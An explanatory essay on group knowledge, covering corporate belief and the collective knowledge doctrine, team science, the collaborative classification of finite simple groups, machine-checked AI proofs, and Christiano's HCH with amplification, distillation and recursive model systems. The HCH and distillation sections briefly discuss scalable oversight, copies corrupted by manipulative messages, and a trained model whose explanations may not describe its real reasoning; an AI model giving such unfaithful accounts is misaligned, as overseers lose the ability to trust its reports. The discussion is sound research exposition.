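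Lackey has a good answer here, because "the Darmanians" refers to the individual people. The operative members determine what the state of Darmania believes, and it is natural to say that a state with a superstitious government believes in witches. Ball draws the same distinction between what a jury believes and what the jurors believe. Simion notes that someone could construct parallel cases for an organised group such as a philosophy department, but it is less obvious what to say about them. If the committee that runs the department knows something that most of the lecturers deny, people may well disagree about what the department knows.

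Simion herself relies on the distinction when she argues that a jury can be justified when no juror is. A jury exists only because certain rules govern it, and since its main job is to evaluate evidence, she thinks the ban on hearsay is one of its rules for forming beliefs. The jury may therefore ignore hearsay that the jurors may not ignore as individuals. Lackey thinks this shows only that the jury's belief is *legally* justified. Lackey's reply is stronger, because a rule can be part of what defines a group without helping it find the truth. For example, a tobacco company's charter could require its board to disregard research on cancer.

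Nagel asks what happens when a group chooses its members for their beliefs. The directors of the tobacco company know that smoking is harmful, but they could enlarge the board with people who sincerely think it is safe until the original directors were a small minority. On Lackey's account the company would then believe that smoking is safe, and would no longer be lying when it said so. Nagel is willing to accept that, but the company would be no less to blame than before. Judgements about responsibility, which Lackey relies on throughout her book, may therefore be a poor guide to what a group believes.

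The new directors' beliefs might even be justified. In the 1950s, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee funded large numbers of small studies and publicised the few with reassuring results. A board that had seen only those few might discuss them carefully and find nothing wrong. Lackey could say that anyone who runs a tobacco company ought to read the rest of the research, so the board fails condition 2. That is a reasonable answer, and Nagel allows that some reading of the condition may solve the problem. But tying justification to individual members was supposed to stop the company from manipulating its evidence, and on this answer the duty to investigate does that instead.

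Nagel's other example is harder for Lackey. Nagel searched for a restaurant in Google's browser, used Google's maps to walk there, stayed about 90 minutes and used the maps again to walk back to her hotel. She thinks Google knows where she had dinner, although nobody who works there has any belief about it. Google later treated her differently as a result. By contrast, Starbucks does not know that she was in its shop, even though a barista met her in person and sold her coffee for cash.

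Lackey could say that Google merely stores the information, as an archive does. But an archive's contents go unused until somebody reads them, whereas Google's systems use the record of Nagel's evening to select what to show her. This use is also more flexible than the UN commission's prearranged vote, because one record can affect many later decisions. Nagel suggests that a defender of Lackey might count such systems as operative members. That would save the wording of condition 1a but give up the idea that a group's knowledge depends on what people believe. Nagel is unsure whether ordinary ideas about belief apply to companies like Google.

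### What a company says without knowing it

Hyska tests Lackey's account of lying, which builds on her account of group belief, with a case about a drug company. At a press conference, someone asks the company's spokesperson whether its slow-release opioid is safe if the coating is crushed. She does not know, so she says yes, guessing that the company thinks it is. Most of the board know from confidential tests that crushing the pill makes an overdose more likely. The company has asserted something it believes to be false, but nobody meant to deceive the public.

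Suppose that one executive kept the spokesperson and the board apart so that this would happen. Hyska thinks Lackey should want to say that the company lied, since the executive designed the arrangement to evade responsibility. Lackey holds that a lie requires an intention to deceive, and the company can have that intention only if a group can intend something that few or none of its members intend. But Lackey also argues that a group can do something that its members don't do only if one person could authorise another to do it for them. A person can authorise someone else to speak for them, but not to intend for them. Lackey must therefore give up this principle or accept that the company did not lie.

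None of this shows that the company lacks knowledge, but it does show a difference between Lackey's account and Kallestrup's improved summative account. Kallestrup requires operative members to know of each other's knowledge, and Lackey does not. If every director has seen the tests but thinks that the others have not, Lackey's account implies that the company believes the crushed pill is dangerous. It may also imply that the company believes it thinks the pill is safe, because each director believes that the others think so.

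### Adding up what employees know

Courts face a practical version of these questions when a company breaks the law and each employee knew only some of the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1987, the bank had a duty to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank did not file the reports on time.

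The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another a second part and another a third, the bank knew all three. The jury convicted, and the appeals court approved the instruction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their staff, and that a bank should not escape liability because no single employee had put the parts together.

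This *collective knowledge doctrine* treats something close to distributed knowledge as actual knowledge. Lackey discusses the doctrine in her book and rejects the idea that a group knows the sum of what its members know. On her account, the bank did not know that the rule covered several cheques at once if no operative member believed this. The bank might still be at fault, because its staff should have put together what they knew.

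Even in this case, the judge did not let the jury infer a guilty state of mind by combining innocent facts. The offence also had to be wilful, so the jury had to find either that an employee had deliberately failed to report or that the bank, as an organisation, had shown flagrant indifference to its duties.

Later courts have been firmer about this limit. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a securities fraud case, another appeals court looked for the necessary state of mind in the officials who made or approved the misleading statements, not in the combined knowledge of the company's staff. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the government sued a contractor under the False Claims Act for allegedly concealing conflicts of interest while it advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Act applies to those who know that a claim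 is false, deliberately avoid finding out or recklessly disregard the truth. The appeals court set aside the verdict under that Act because the instructions let jurors combine what different employees knew, even if no employee had any of these three states of mind.

These rulings separate "the firm knew" from "the firm should have known". If three employees each know a harmless fact and nobody puts the facts together, as someone at a competent firm would have, the firm may be negligent, or reckless if it ignored an obvious risk. It does not follow that the firm knew the conclusion or meant to deceive anyone. Nagel quotes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew on a tobacco company whose board sets up procedures to avoid taking a position on the harms of smoking. Pettigrew thinks the company is liable because those procedures cannot be trusted to give it the beliefs it needs to keep its customers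 safe. He calls this wilful blindness, a term he takes from a legal study of the Bank of New England case.

Lackey treats "should have known" in much the same way. Evidence that a group ought to have gathered can destroy the justification for a belief it already holds, as it did for the detectives who stopped after ten minutes. But it cannot give the group a belief that none of its operative members has. We have reason to blame the bank if it failed in its duty to put the facts together, but that duty doesn't show that it already knew the answer.

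## Dividing a question among specialists

The employees of the Bank of New England never combined what they knew. Members of a scientific team do, and they usually believe the result, but perhaps none of them could have checked all of it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asks who knows the result of such work.

### A paper with 99 authors

His example is an article by 99 physicists about charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. One of the authors, William Bugg, described the work to him. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five regional groups then went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. The West Coast group alone spent about 60 person-years on its third of the data.

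Many of the article's 99 authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. A few wrote the draft, but Hardwig warns against assuming that those few understood the whole experiment. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it.

Hardwig reduces this kind of collaboration to a chain of five people. With details loosely based on the experiment, it looks like this:

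- A knows that the cameras were working (m).
- B knows how intense the beam was (n).
- C knows that A knows m, and that if m is true, the photographs show 47 charm events (o).
- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and also that n and o together give the rate at which the beam produces charmed particles (p).
- E reads the article and knows that D knows p.

Suppose that nobody can find out p in any other way, and that nobody who believes p knows m, n and o except on other people's word. Hardwig offers two conclusions and leaves the choice to the reader. The first is that D and E know p, so a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it. The second is that neither of them is entitled to say "I know that p", only "We know that p", because the knower is the community of all five. The second conclusion keeps the old idea that a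 knower must understand what she knows and have evidence for it, but not the idea that the knower is always a person. Someone could also deny that anybody knows p, though Hardwig points out that much of modern science would then not be knowledge.

D and E both believe p, whereas the members of the UN commission had never heard of its finding. Hardwig's first conclusion therefore doesn't require group knowledge, and accepting it means giving up less than he suggests. He argues that E has no evidence for p, only evidence that D knows what he is talking about, because the case for p is no stronger after E has heard of it. That is true of the case as a whole, but D's word makes p more likely for E, who has not seen the data, and we normally call that evidence. D's word would add nothing only for someone who had already weighed all the data.

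The idea that someone can know a claim without understanding it is harder to accept. Hardwig imagines a physicist with unsurpassed credentials telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle, though Hardwig doesn't know what either term means. He may be sure that the sentence is true, but it is odd to say that he knows the fact it states.

### Who gets the credit for a joint result

In 2014, the philosopher Jeroen de Ridder defended the view that scientific knowledge is collective. He counts knowledge as collective when scientists depend on one another so heavily that only a group can meet the requirement of justification. Hardwig's chain fits this description, since D's grounds for p consist of work by A, B and C that D could not have done himself. But a group can be needed for justification without having a belief of its own. Someone who prefers Hardwig's first conclusion could agree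 with de Ridder about the grounds and still say that D rather than the group knows p.

Pritchard's scheme in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* has three levels, and he explains the first two by comparing colleagues with instruments. An astronomer learning to use the Hubble telescope gains knowledge with its help, but the telescope remains a tool. After years of practice, she may use it so fluently that she talks of "seeing" distant galaxies, and Pritchard would then count the telescope as part of her own cognitive process. Similarly, relying on a colleague's word gives *socially facilitated* knowledge and a long, close collaboration can give *socially extended* knowledge, both of which Pritchard credits to individuals.

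At the third level, which Pritchard calls *distributed* knowledge, the success belongs to the group and not to any of its members. (Epistemic logic uses the same term for a different notion, which requires no joint work.) Accepting this level commits us to a group agent with beliefs of its own, so Pritchard wants a reason to think that the first two levels are not enough. He considers the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's study of high-energy physics, a field where huge teams run experiments that no individual is responsible for overall. The teams coordinate through a grid of meetings, including informal "meetings after the meeting". Pritchard thinks that what the members individually know may explain a team's success, though he understands the temptation to treat the team itself as a knower.

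Wray objects to the second level on the grounds that when a researcher turns out to have falsified evidence, his colleagues blame him and not the team. This suggests to him that responsibility stays with individuals even in very close collaborations. Pritchard replies that socially extended knowledge already belongs to an individual, and that the objection threatens only the third level. Even there the objection is not decisive, because ninety-nine people can share the credit for a measurement and still blame one of them for faking his readings.

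If Pritchard is right, E knows the rate as long as she used some judgement in trusting the article, and there is no need to say that the team knows it too. But no individual knew in detail how the experiment established the rate.

### Knowing the parts of an answer

Joshua Habgood-Coote's account fits this second kind of knowledge better because it starts from questions. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, apply it to an enormous mathematical proof. Their simpler example is the sentence "NASA knows how to make a space shuttle". The programmer knows how to design the software, the chemist knows how to make the fuel, and so on. The question of how to make a shuttle divides into smaller questions, different members know the answers to these, and their answers combine to answer the original question.

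Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call this the *cumulative* reading of the sentence. Similarly, "The removal men carried forty boxes upstairs" can be true even if no man carried all forty and no two men ever lifted a box together. The cumulative reading does not imply that everyone at NASA could build a shuttle, or that NASA has a mind.

The account also requires knowledge of how the parts fit together. Without this requirement, too many groups would count as having knowledge. Lackey's three Chicago police officers each knew part of the answer to where the missing boy was, but none of them knew that the parts belonged to one question. On this account, then, the police did not know where he was, which seems right. A team that has planned its division of labour is much more likely to know how its parts fit together.

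### The classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, where the set and rule satisfy four axioms. The quarter turns of a square are an example, since one turn followed by another always gives the same result as a turn in the set. Finite *simple* groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of three families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The best known sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

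According to *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (Steingart, 2012), more than 100 mathematicians worked on the proof over more than 30 years. It took up between 300 and 500 articles and between 5,000 and 10,000 journal pages. By 1994, three mathematicians who were rewriting it had raised the estimate to between 10,000 and 15,000 pages. These ranges are wide because even the people at the centre of the project were unsure which papers made up the proof.

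The project had no central manager, though Daniel Gorenstein came closest to being one. He proposed a 16-step plan in 1971 and later announced that the proof had been complete since February 1981. The proof was still incomplete because one step, the classification of quasithin groups, relied on a faulty sketch. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a monograph of about 1,000 pages.

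No single person could vouch for the whole proof. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell report that nobody has read all of it, and that perhaps a dozen people had a fairly detailed overview when Gorenstein declared it finished. None of them could use all its techniques. Even the reviewers of single papers sometimes gave up. One wrote of a 260-page article that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein admitted much the same about another paper and later said that its referee could not follow it either.

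The papers also contain many errors. Group theorists called most of these *local*, meaning that an expert could fix them with known methods, and they were willing to accept a proof that contained them. A proof's standing therefore depends on having such experts, because an error they can fix today may be one that nobody can fix after they retire. The line between local errors and more serious ones is also unclear. The community had been treating one step as settled when a thousand pages of it were missing, which was plainly more than a local error.

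Group theorists also argued that somebody would surely have noticed a serious mistake or a missing group, because so many people had worked in the field from so many directions. A lack of reports can give us knowledge in this way. For example, a person can know that her country did not go to war yesterday because she would have heard about it. This works only if people are looking, can find what they are looking for, and report it when they do.

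The argument is stronger for missing groups than for mistakes. Anyone who discovered a new sporadic group could publish it, whereas mathematicians who find an error often just write to the author. But John Thompson, one of the leading contributors, answered "absolutely not" when asked whether he thought he could find a group that the classification had missed. If he was right that he couldn't, his failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The proof also had a serious gap around 1980, when the community was relying on this argument.

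People who believed the theorem in 1981 were right, as far as anyone can tell, but the proof they relied on did not yet establish it. They were like a man who reads the correct time off a stopped clock, though they had much better reasons than he did to expect their conclusion to be true.

### Knowing a theorem and knowing its proof

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell separate three things that a mathematician might have:

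- *Knowledge that the theorem is true*, which she can get from someone else's word.
- *Knowledge of the proof.* She understands its shape and key steps, and knows how to carry most of them out. Students who have watched a teacher prove Pythagoras's theorem can have this.
- *Knowledge from proving.* She has carried out the proof, or followed it through step by step, and believes the theorem because of that.

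The accounts disagree less about the first of these than one might expect. On Hardwig's first conclusion, a mathematician who cites the classification theorem can know it even though she has read only a tiny part of the proof, but on his second she may only say "we know". Pritchard can agree with the first conclusion and call her knowledge socially facilitated. De Ridder's conditions fit the case very well, since the grounds for the theorem are beyond the reach of any one person. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think that individuals can know the theorem on the community's word, as readers could know that the Higgs boson exists once the physicists at CERN had announced it. But this depends on the proof being sound, and they do not claim to have shown that anyone can rule out serious errors.

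For the other two, they argue that the only possible knower is the community of group theorists. If each contributor still understood his own part in 2004, and the community together understood how the parts fitted, the community knew the proof on the cumulative reading. It does not have to be a group agent with beliefs and plans. This is a good answer to Pritchard's challenge because the group knows something that no member does, without the demanding assumption he attaches to his third level. His three levels leave no obvious room for this kind of knowledge.

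Gorenstein and others had died by 2004, so there may have been parts of the proof that nobody alive understood. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell say we would then have to count dead group theorists as members of the community. That would bring their view much closer to Bird's, which holds that a community can know something no living person is aware of. Their view would also lose the advantage of basing group knowledge on what members understand.

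The other weak point is the knowledge of how the parts fit together. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell say that no individual had all of this knowledge, so it must also have been divided among several people. The community then needed somebody who knew how those pieces fitted together, or it was in the same position as the Chicago police. Gorenstein's plan probably met this need for the broad outline, but it is less clear that anything met it for the details.

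The mathematician Kevin Buzzard is more sceptical of the enterprise. He complains that the published proof still seems to rely on papers that cite others that never appeared, and he worries that some theorems will be impossible to reconstruct in 20 years. A second-generation proof, with eight of an expected eleven volumes published by 2021, is meant to help. It corrects errors and records results that everyone in the field once knew but nobody had written down. However, part of what the original authors knew was skill, which books do not preserve well.

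### Proofs that no person may have read

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko wrote that a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can look over the whole of it and thereby come to know the conclusion. He had in mind the Four Colour Theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved by using a computer to check a large number of cases. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell reply that a community can survey a proof that no individual can, with different people going through different parts. That works for the classification because people wrote every part of it. Machines now write entire proofs, and these may have parts that nobody has gone through.

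In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems, produced by an internal version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. The manuscript was 249 pages long, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a step still to be proved.

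A much larger release followed on 6 October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

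The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that one agent responding to one prompt produced nearly all of the results, so this was not mainly a case of divided labour. By contrast, a large swarm of agents had worked on OpenAI's solution, released in September, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

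#### Results without a formal check

Readers depend on the model's reliability and on whatever experts have managed to read for results without a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. The company revised 14 others. These numbers don't measure how many manuscripts contain errors, because hardly anyone had had time to check them.

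Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that Lean has not checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. A list of successes alone doesn't show how good the model is, so the failures would help anyone who hopes to rely on it as Hardwig's layman relies on an expert.

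Outsiders have even less evidence for a result that OpenAI announced on 26 October. The company claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework of particle physics, has a sound basis. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, it is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide whether they are convinced. Until they are, nobody outside has good reason to claim to know the result. If they approve it, others will be relying on their word, much as E relied on D's.

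#### Results with a formal check

A successful Lean check is far stronger evidence than a referee's approval, because the computer checks every step of a thousand-page proof, including the tedious ones a referee might skip. The check establishes that the *formal* statement follows from the axioms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that is building a set of unsolved problems for testing AI systems, adds that this gives us confidence only if the formal version states the problem correctly. It had an AI system translate 18 of its 68 problems into Lean, and warns that the translations may contain mistakes.

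Such mistakes are easy to make. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if 3 and 5 are natural numbers, since there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who overlooks this may correctly prove the wrong theorem. A mathematician who relies on the checker must therefore still read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof, which is usually much longer.

Once she has done this, she knows that the theorem is true, assuming the software works. Her position is like that of the astronomer who uses a telescope competently. But if asked why the theorem is true, she may be able to say only that the program accepted a proof. She does not know the proof, and she has not gained knowledge from proving. She could get both by working through the Lean code, but the main idea may be hard to find in code that spells out every small step.

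Reading the accompanying paper may not be enough to understand why a computer-checked theorem holds, as the Navier–Stokes case shows. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to what the paper says. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the computer never checked the argument in the paper. A reader could know from the code that the theorem is true and still learn a mistaken explanation from the paper.

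The community can't make up for what she lacks either, though it could with the classification. On the cumulative reading, a community understands a proof when its members understand the parts, so it doesn't understand a machine's proof if nobody has understood any part of it. Hiller and Randall count devices as part of a group's structure, so they might say that mathematicians collectively know a theorem once their checker has accepted it. But this would only be knowledge that the theorem is true.

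Hardwig's chain has to end with someone who has the evidence, but here it ends with a program. This matters less than it seems to, because anyone with the file can rerun the check, whereas E could not repeat the experiment at Stanford. Whether a person can learn from a source that knows nothing is a more general question about testimony.

Some mathematicians have begun trying to understand the machine proofs, with mixed success. One could not understand the manuscript on a favourite problem of his, according to a colleague's article cited by Infobae. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the major results. If these events succeed with the longest proofs, the understanding will probably be spread across many people, each able to explain a part.

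## How a tree of human copies answers a question

In HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", everyone who works on a question is a copy of the same person, unlike the mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups, who had different training and knowledge. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined HCH in January 2016. In his definition, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him.

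The imitated Hugh also has the machine, so he can consult another imitated Hugh, who can consult another, and so on. These copies form a tree. The *root copy* receives the original question, and a *leaf copy* answers without consulting anyone.

Christiano wanted a precise stand-in for "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what a person would conclude with far more thought than he has time for. He said the idea had plenty of problems but he knew of nothing better. He also meant it as a target for training AI systems. A developer has no examples of what Hugh would say after a thousand years of thought, but can train a system to predict what Hugh says after an hour in which he may consult that same system. Christiano hoped that such a system would be as capable as the underlying predictor and still reflect Hugh's judgment, though he was unsure of both. If Hugh is more guarded about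 what he relies on, the system is likely to be safer, but it is less capable.

### How the questions come to an end

If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and nobody does any work. It works better if he answers the questions he can and splits the rest into smaller ones. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it from three lemmas and ask for a proof of each. The copy who receives the first lemma may split it again. A copy who gets stuck can reply that he doesn't know how to make progress.

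If a question can lead back to itself, the definition may not determine what the machine says. Suppose Hugh answers a question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its answer. Then a machine that says "yes" and one that says "no" both imitate him perfectly. Worse, the machine could give an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it, whatever the question was.

A fixed limit on the number of copies removes the circles. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought, a research organisation that studies how to split up difficult thinking, gives each copy a budget of further calls. The copy decides how many calls each sub-question may use and gets back any that his helpers don't use.

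### Multiplying 351 by 5,019

Ought's example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?" The root copy has a workspace with the question at the top, room for sub-questions, and a space for his reply. He splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1. He can multiply by 1 without help, so he asks other copies for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, and then asks another copy to add the three products.

| Copy | What he sees | What he returns |
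|---|---|---|
| First helper | What is 300 × 5019? | 1,505,700 |
| Second helper | What is 50 × 5019? | 250,950 |
| Third helper | What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019? | 1,761,669 |
| Root copy | What is 351 × 5019?, and the three sub-questions with their answers | 1,761,669 |

The third helper works out the final number, but he isn't told that it is the product of 351 and 5,019. The root copy knows what the number is for, but he takes it from his workspace without doing the addition or seeing how the helpers reached their answers. The first helper, for example, may have asked another copy for 3 × 5,019 and put two zeros on the end.

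Before the questions arrive, all the copies have the same information, so their distributed knowledge is just what Hugh knows on his own. If Hugh were logically omniscient, he would know the product immediately and would not need the tree. HCH can help only because working out an answer takes time, and the copies together have more time than Hugh has alone.

### A billion copies with a day each

A reader commenting on Christiano's post asked how hard a problem the tree could solve if it had ten levels, and each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could solve a problem roughly as hard as getting from no calculus to general relativity, assuming copies could use pointers to pass on text without reading it. He added that the answer depended on the person and was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic.

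If the root copy is level one, the tree has 1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 copies. If each works for one day, together they do about three million person-years of work. Nine out of ten are leaf copies, who consult nobody. An eleventh level would raise the total to about 30 million person-years.

The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. This is a serious difficulty because no one in the tree has three million years of experience. A mathematician who lived that long could build on what she learned last year, but a copy who reinvents the derivative can pass on only what the copy above him can absorb in a day, along with nine other answers. So the tree could reach general relativity only if the work divides into pieces that a man who doesn't know calculus can handle in a day. Christiano's guess depends on the work dividing this way, and the number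 of copies isn't evidence that it does.

### What a copy can read and what the tree keeps

The details of the tree affect how much any copy can understand. Ought allows each person only 15 minutes, but if the clock stopped while he waited for his helpers, he could keep thinking and get more time. Ought prefers to have one worker ask the first sub-question and a different worker read the workspace when the answer arrives and decide what to ask next. Several people then take turns as the root copy, and any thoughts they didn't write down are lost.

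The tree may also limit how much text a copy can see. With *high-bandwidth oversight*, he reads as much as he can in the time available. Some text, such as a misleading argument or a threat, might corrupt him, and he would then pass it on to other copies. A large tree creates many chances for this to happen.

Christiano's proposed solution is *low-bandwidth oversight*, which restricts the messages a copy can receive to a limited set so that people can check how the copy responds to them. He speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ is the number of possible two-word phrases, and 10³⁰ is 100 times the number of possible seven-word phrases.

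William Saunders, who has written several analyses of Christiano's ideas, points out that a table could then replace Hugh. A team could go through all 100 million messages and write down which sub-questions to ask in response to each, with a little code to combine the answers. Any reason to doubt that such a table could do a task is therefore also a reason to doubt that low-bandwidth copies could. In a less extreme version that Saunders describes, the team writes a manual and a hired worker follows it. In both versions, the tree's good sense comes mainly from the team that prepared it. Low-bandwidth copies also can't do anything that requires seeing the whole of something at once, such as translating a sentence by feel.

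Christiano thinks that even recognising a picture can be split up in this way. He had played three rounds of a game in which two players argue before a judge about what an image shows. One player says that the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that the left ear is bounded by two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on. If the players end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano believes that the honest player can easily win. If so, copies could work up from the pixels in the same way, and the root copy could correctly answer "a cat" although no copy had seen the whole picture. Three rounds are thin evidence, however, and a judge who hears two people argue gets help that a copy in HCH does not.

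Pointers let a copy work with text that is too long for him to read or that he should not see. In Ought's version, the root copy can write "What is [300] × [5019]?", and his helper sees only "What is #1 × #2?" The helper can open #2 and read the number, or he can ask someone else whether #1 equals 1 without looking at it. The same method lets copies sort a list of a million items, or read a book a sentence at a time by following a pointer from each sentence to the next. Ought notes that a tree with pointers can in principle carry out any computation a computer can, with each copy doing one small step. The final answer can contain pointers too, so the root copy could return a long report he has not read.

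In Christiano's original version, now called *weak* HCH, copies communicate only through questions and answers. Copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times without finding out. In *strong* HCH, which he proposed later, copies can also message each other directly and read from and write to a shared memory. If one copy asks another for the size of an American football field and then asks "What about a soccer field?", the second copy understands the follow-up because his workspace still contains the first exchange. A copy can also leave a lemma in the shared memory for others to find, as Dr N left his result in a journal.

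Finally, the tree may keep or discard the record of the copies' work. The overall answer might be wrong even if each copy handles his own question sensibly, because nobody sees how everything fits together. Ought therefore suggests a command that gives a copy a pointer to the record of the whole computation, which he and his helpers can examine. He might ask whether anyone searched through more than a million options. But he has no more time to read than the other copies, so he has to divide up the checking too. Ought expects this to be hard for the same reasons that solving any complex problem in small pieces is hard.

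### Training a model to imitate the tree

Because nobody can employ a billion copies of Hugh, Christiano planned to train a model to give the answers the tree would give, a step called *distillation*. Distillation alternates with *amplification*, in which a person answers harder questions with the help of the latest model.

Suppose that model 1 imitates Hugh working alone for a day. Hugh then answers a new set of questions, and can consult model 1 ten times on each. Developers train model 2 to give the same answers directly, so model 2 imitates a tree with two levels. Hugh then consults model 2 to produce examples for model 3, and so on. If every imitation were perfect, model 10 would answer like the tree with a billion copies, without anyone having run that tree. If each model needed 10,000 examples, Hugh would have to work for 100,000 days, or about 270 years, instead of three million years.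 According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, one attraction of this method is that developers do not have to specify in advance what counts as a good answer to a complex, vague question.

Real imitations lose details, and the losses could add up over many rounds. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, therefore describes imitation as only part of the plan. The person and his model assistants also rate the new model's work, question it about its reasoning, and occasionally check its explanations very thoroughly. According to the FAQ, each new model should turn out better than the last but weaker than the team that trained it.

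Distillation also affects whether there are reasoning steps to examine. Ought's *Factored Cognition* distinguishes systems in which people supervise the reasoning steps from those in which they supervise only the results. A tree that keeps its workspaces can be the first kind. A distilled model may reach the same answer by a different route, without sub-questions, so nothing in it may correspond to the first helper's 1,505,700. Its explanations might also not describe what it did. The FAQ says there is no guarantee that they would, but argues that honest answers are the easiest way for the model to pass a thorough check.

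### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI built an early system of this general kind in 2021 to summarise books. OpenAI's *Summarizing books* explains that judging a summary of a whole book directly requires reading the book. OpenAI therefore trained a version of its GPT-3 language model to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils model that can summarize books of any length* reports that people could judge the results quickly using the summaries of smaller parts.

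*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes the method as iterated amplification with two changes. The task was divided in a fixed way, so the model never had to decide what to ask, and training started with the leaf tasks instead of the entire tree.

People who had read the books then rated the summaries out of seven. According to KDnuggets' *Scaling human oversight of AI systems for difficult tasks* (2021), 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, about the average for a summary written by a person, and 15% scored five.

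Only the model's calls at the lowest level received the book's own words. The final call received only summaries, which can leave out important details. For example, a letter that someone drops in chapter 2 might explain the ending, though nothing in chapter 2 shows this. If the call that summarises the chapter leaves the letter out, no later call can put it back.

### Models that call themselves

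More recent systems let the model decide how to divide the task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the user's text in a programming environment instead of giving it to the model directly. The root model receives the text's length, a short excerpt from its beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. It writes code that cuts the text into slices and calls a model on each. The code stores the answers in variables, and the root receives only the start of whatever the code prints. The root can return a variable by name as its final answer, so it can deliver a text it has never processed.

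Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the helpers. They tested the system on four tasks:

- *CodeQA* asks multiple-choice questions about large collections of computer code.
- *BrowseComp-Plus* asks questions whose answers are scattered across a few of 1,000 documents.
- *OOLONG* requires the system to classify almost every entry in a long list and combine the results.
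- *OOLONG-Pairs* requires it to find all the pairs of entries that meet some condition.

The table shows the scores out of 100. With two or three levels, helpers can call helpers of their own.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Stored text, no helpers | One level of helpers | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
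| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, almost all the improvement came from storing the text, which was far too long for GPT-5 to take in at once. Helpers made more difference on the two OOLONG tasks, where nearly every entry matters. The benefit of extra levels is less certain, because the gap between one level and three on OOLONG is a single question out of 50, and OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions.

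With a different model, Qwen3-Coder, deeper trees often did worse. Its OOLONG score was 48 with one level of helpers, 26 with two and 32 with three. Zhang and colleagues blame Qwen3-Coder's frequent coding errors, which did more damage when the helpers also wrote code.

How the root divides the task also matters. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 39% alone and 51% when it could call helpers, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26% to 6%. When the researchers added hints about how to split the problems, it scored 32% on mathematics and 66% overall.

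Zhang and colleagues also tried a limited kind of distillation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 recorded runs in which the much larger Qwen3-Coder acted as the root. The small model's scores as a root rose by a median of 28%. It learned to divide up a task but still called helpers for the parts, whereas Christiano's distilled model would answer without them.

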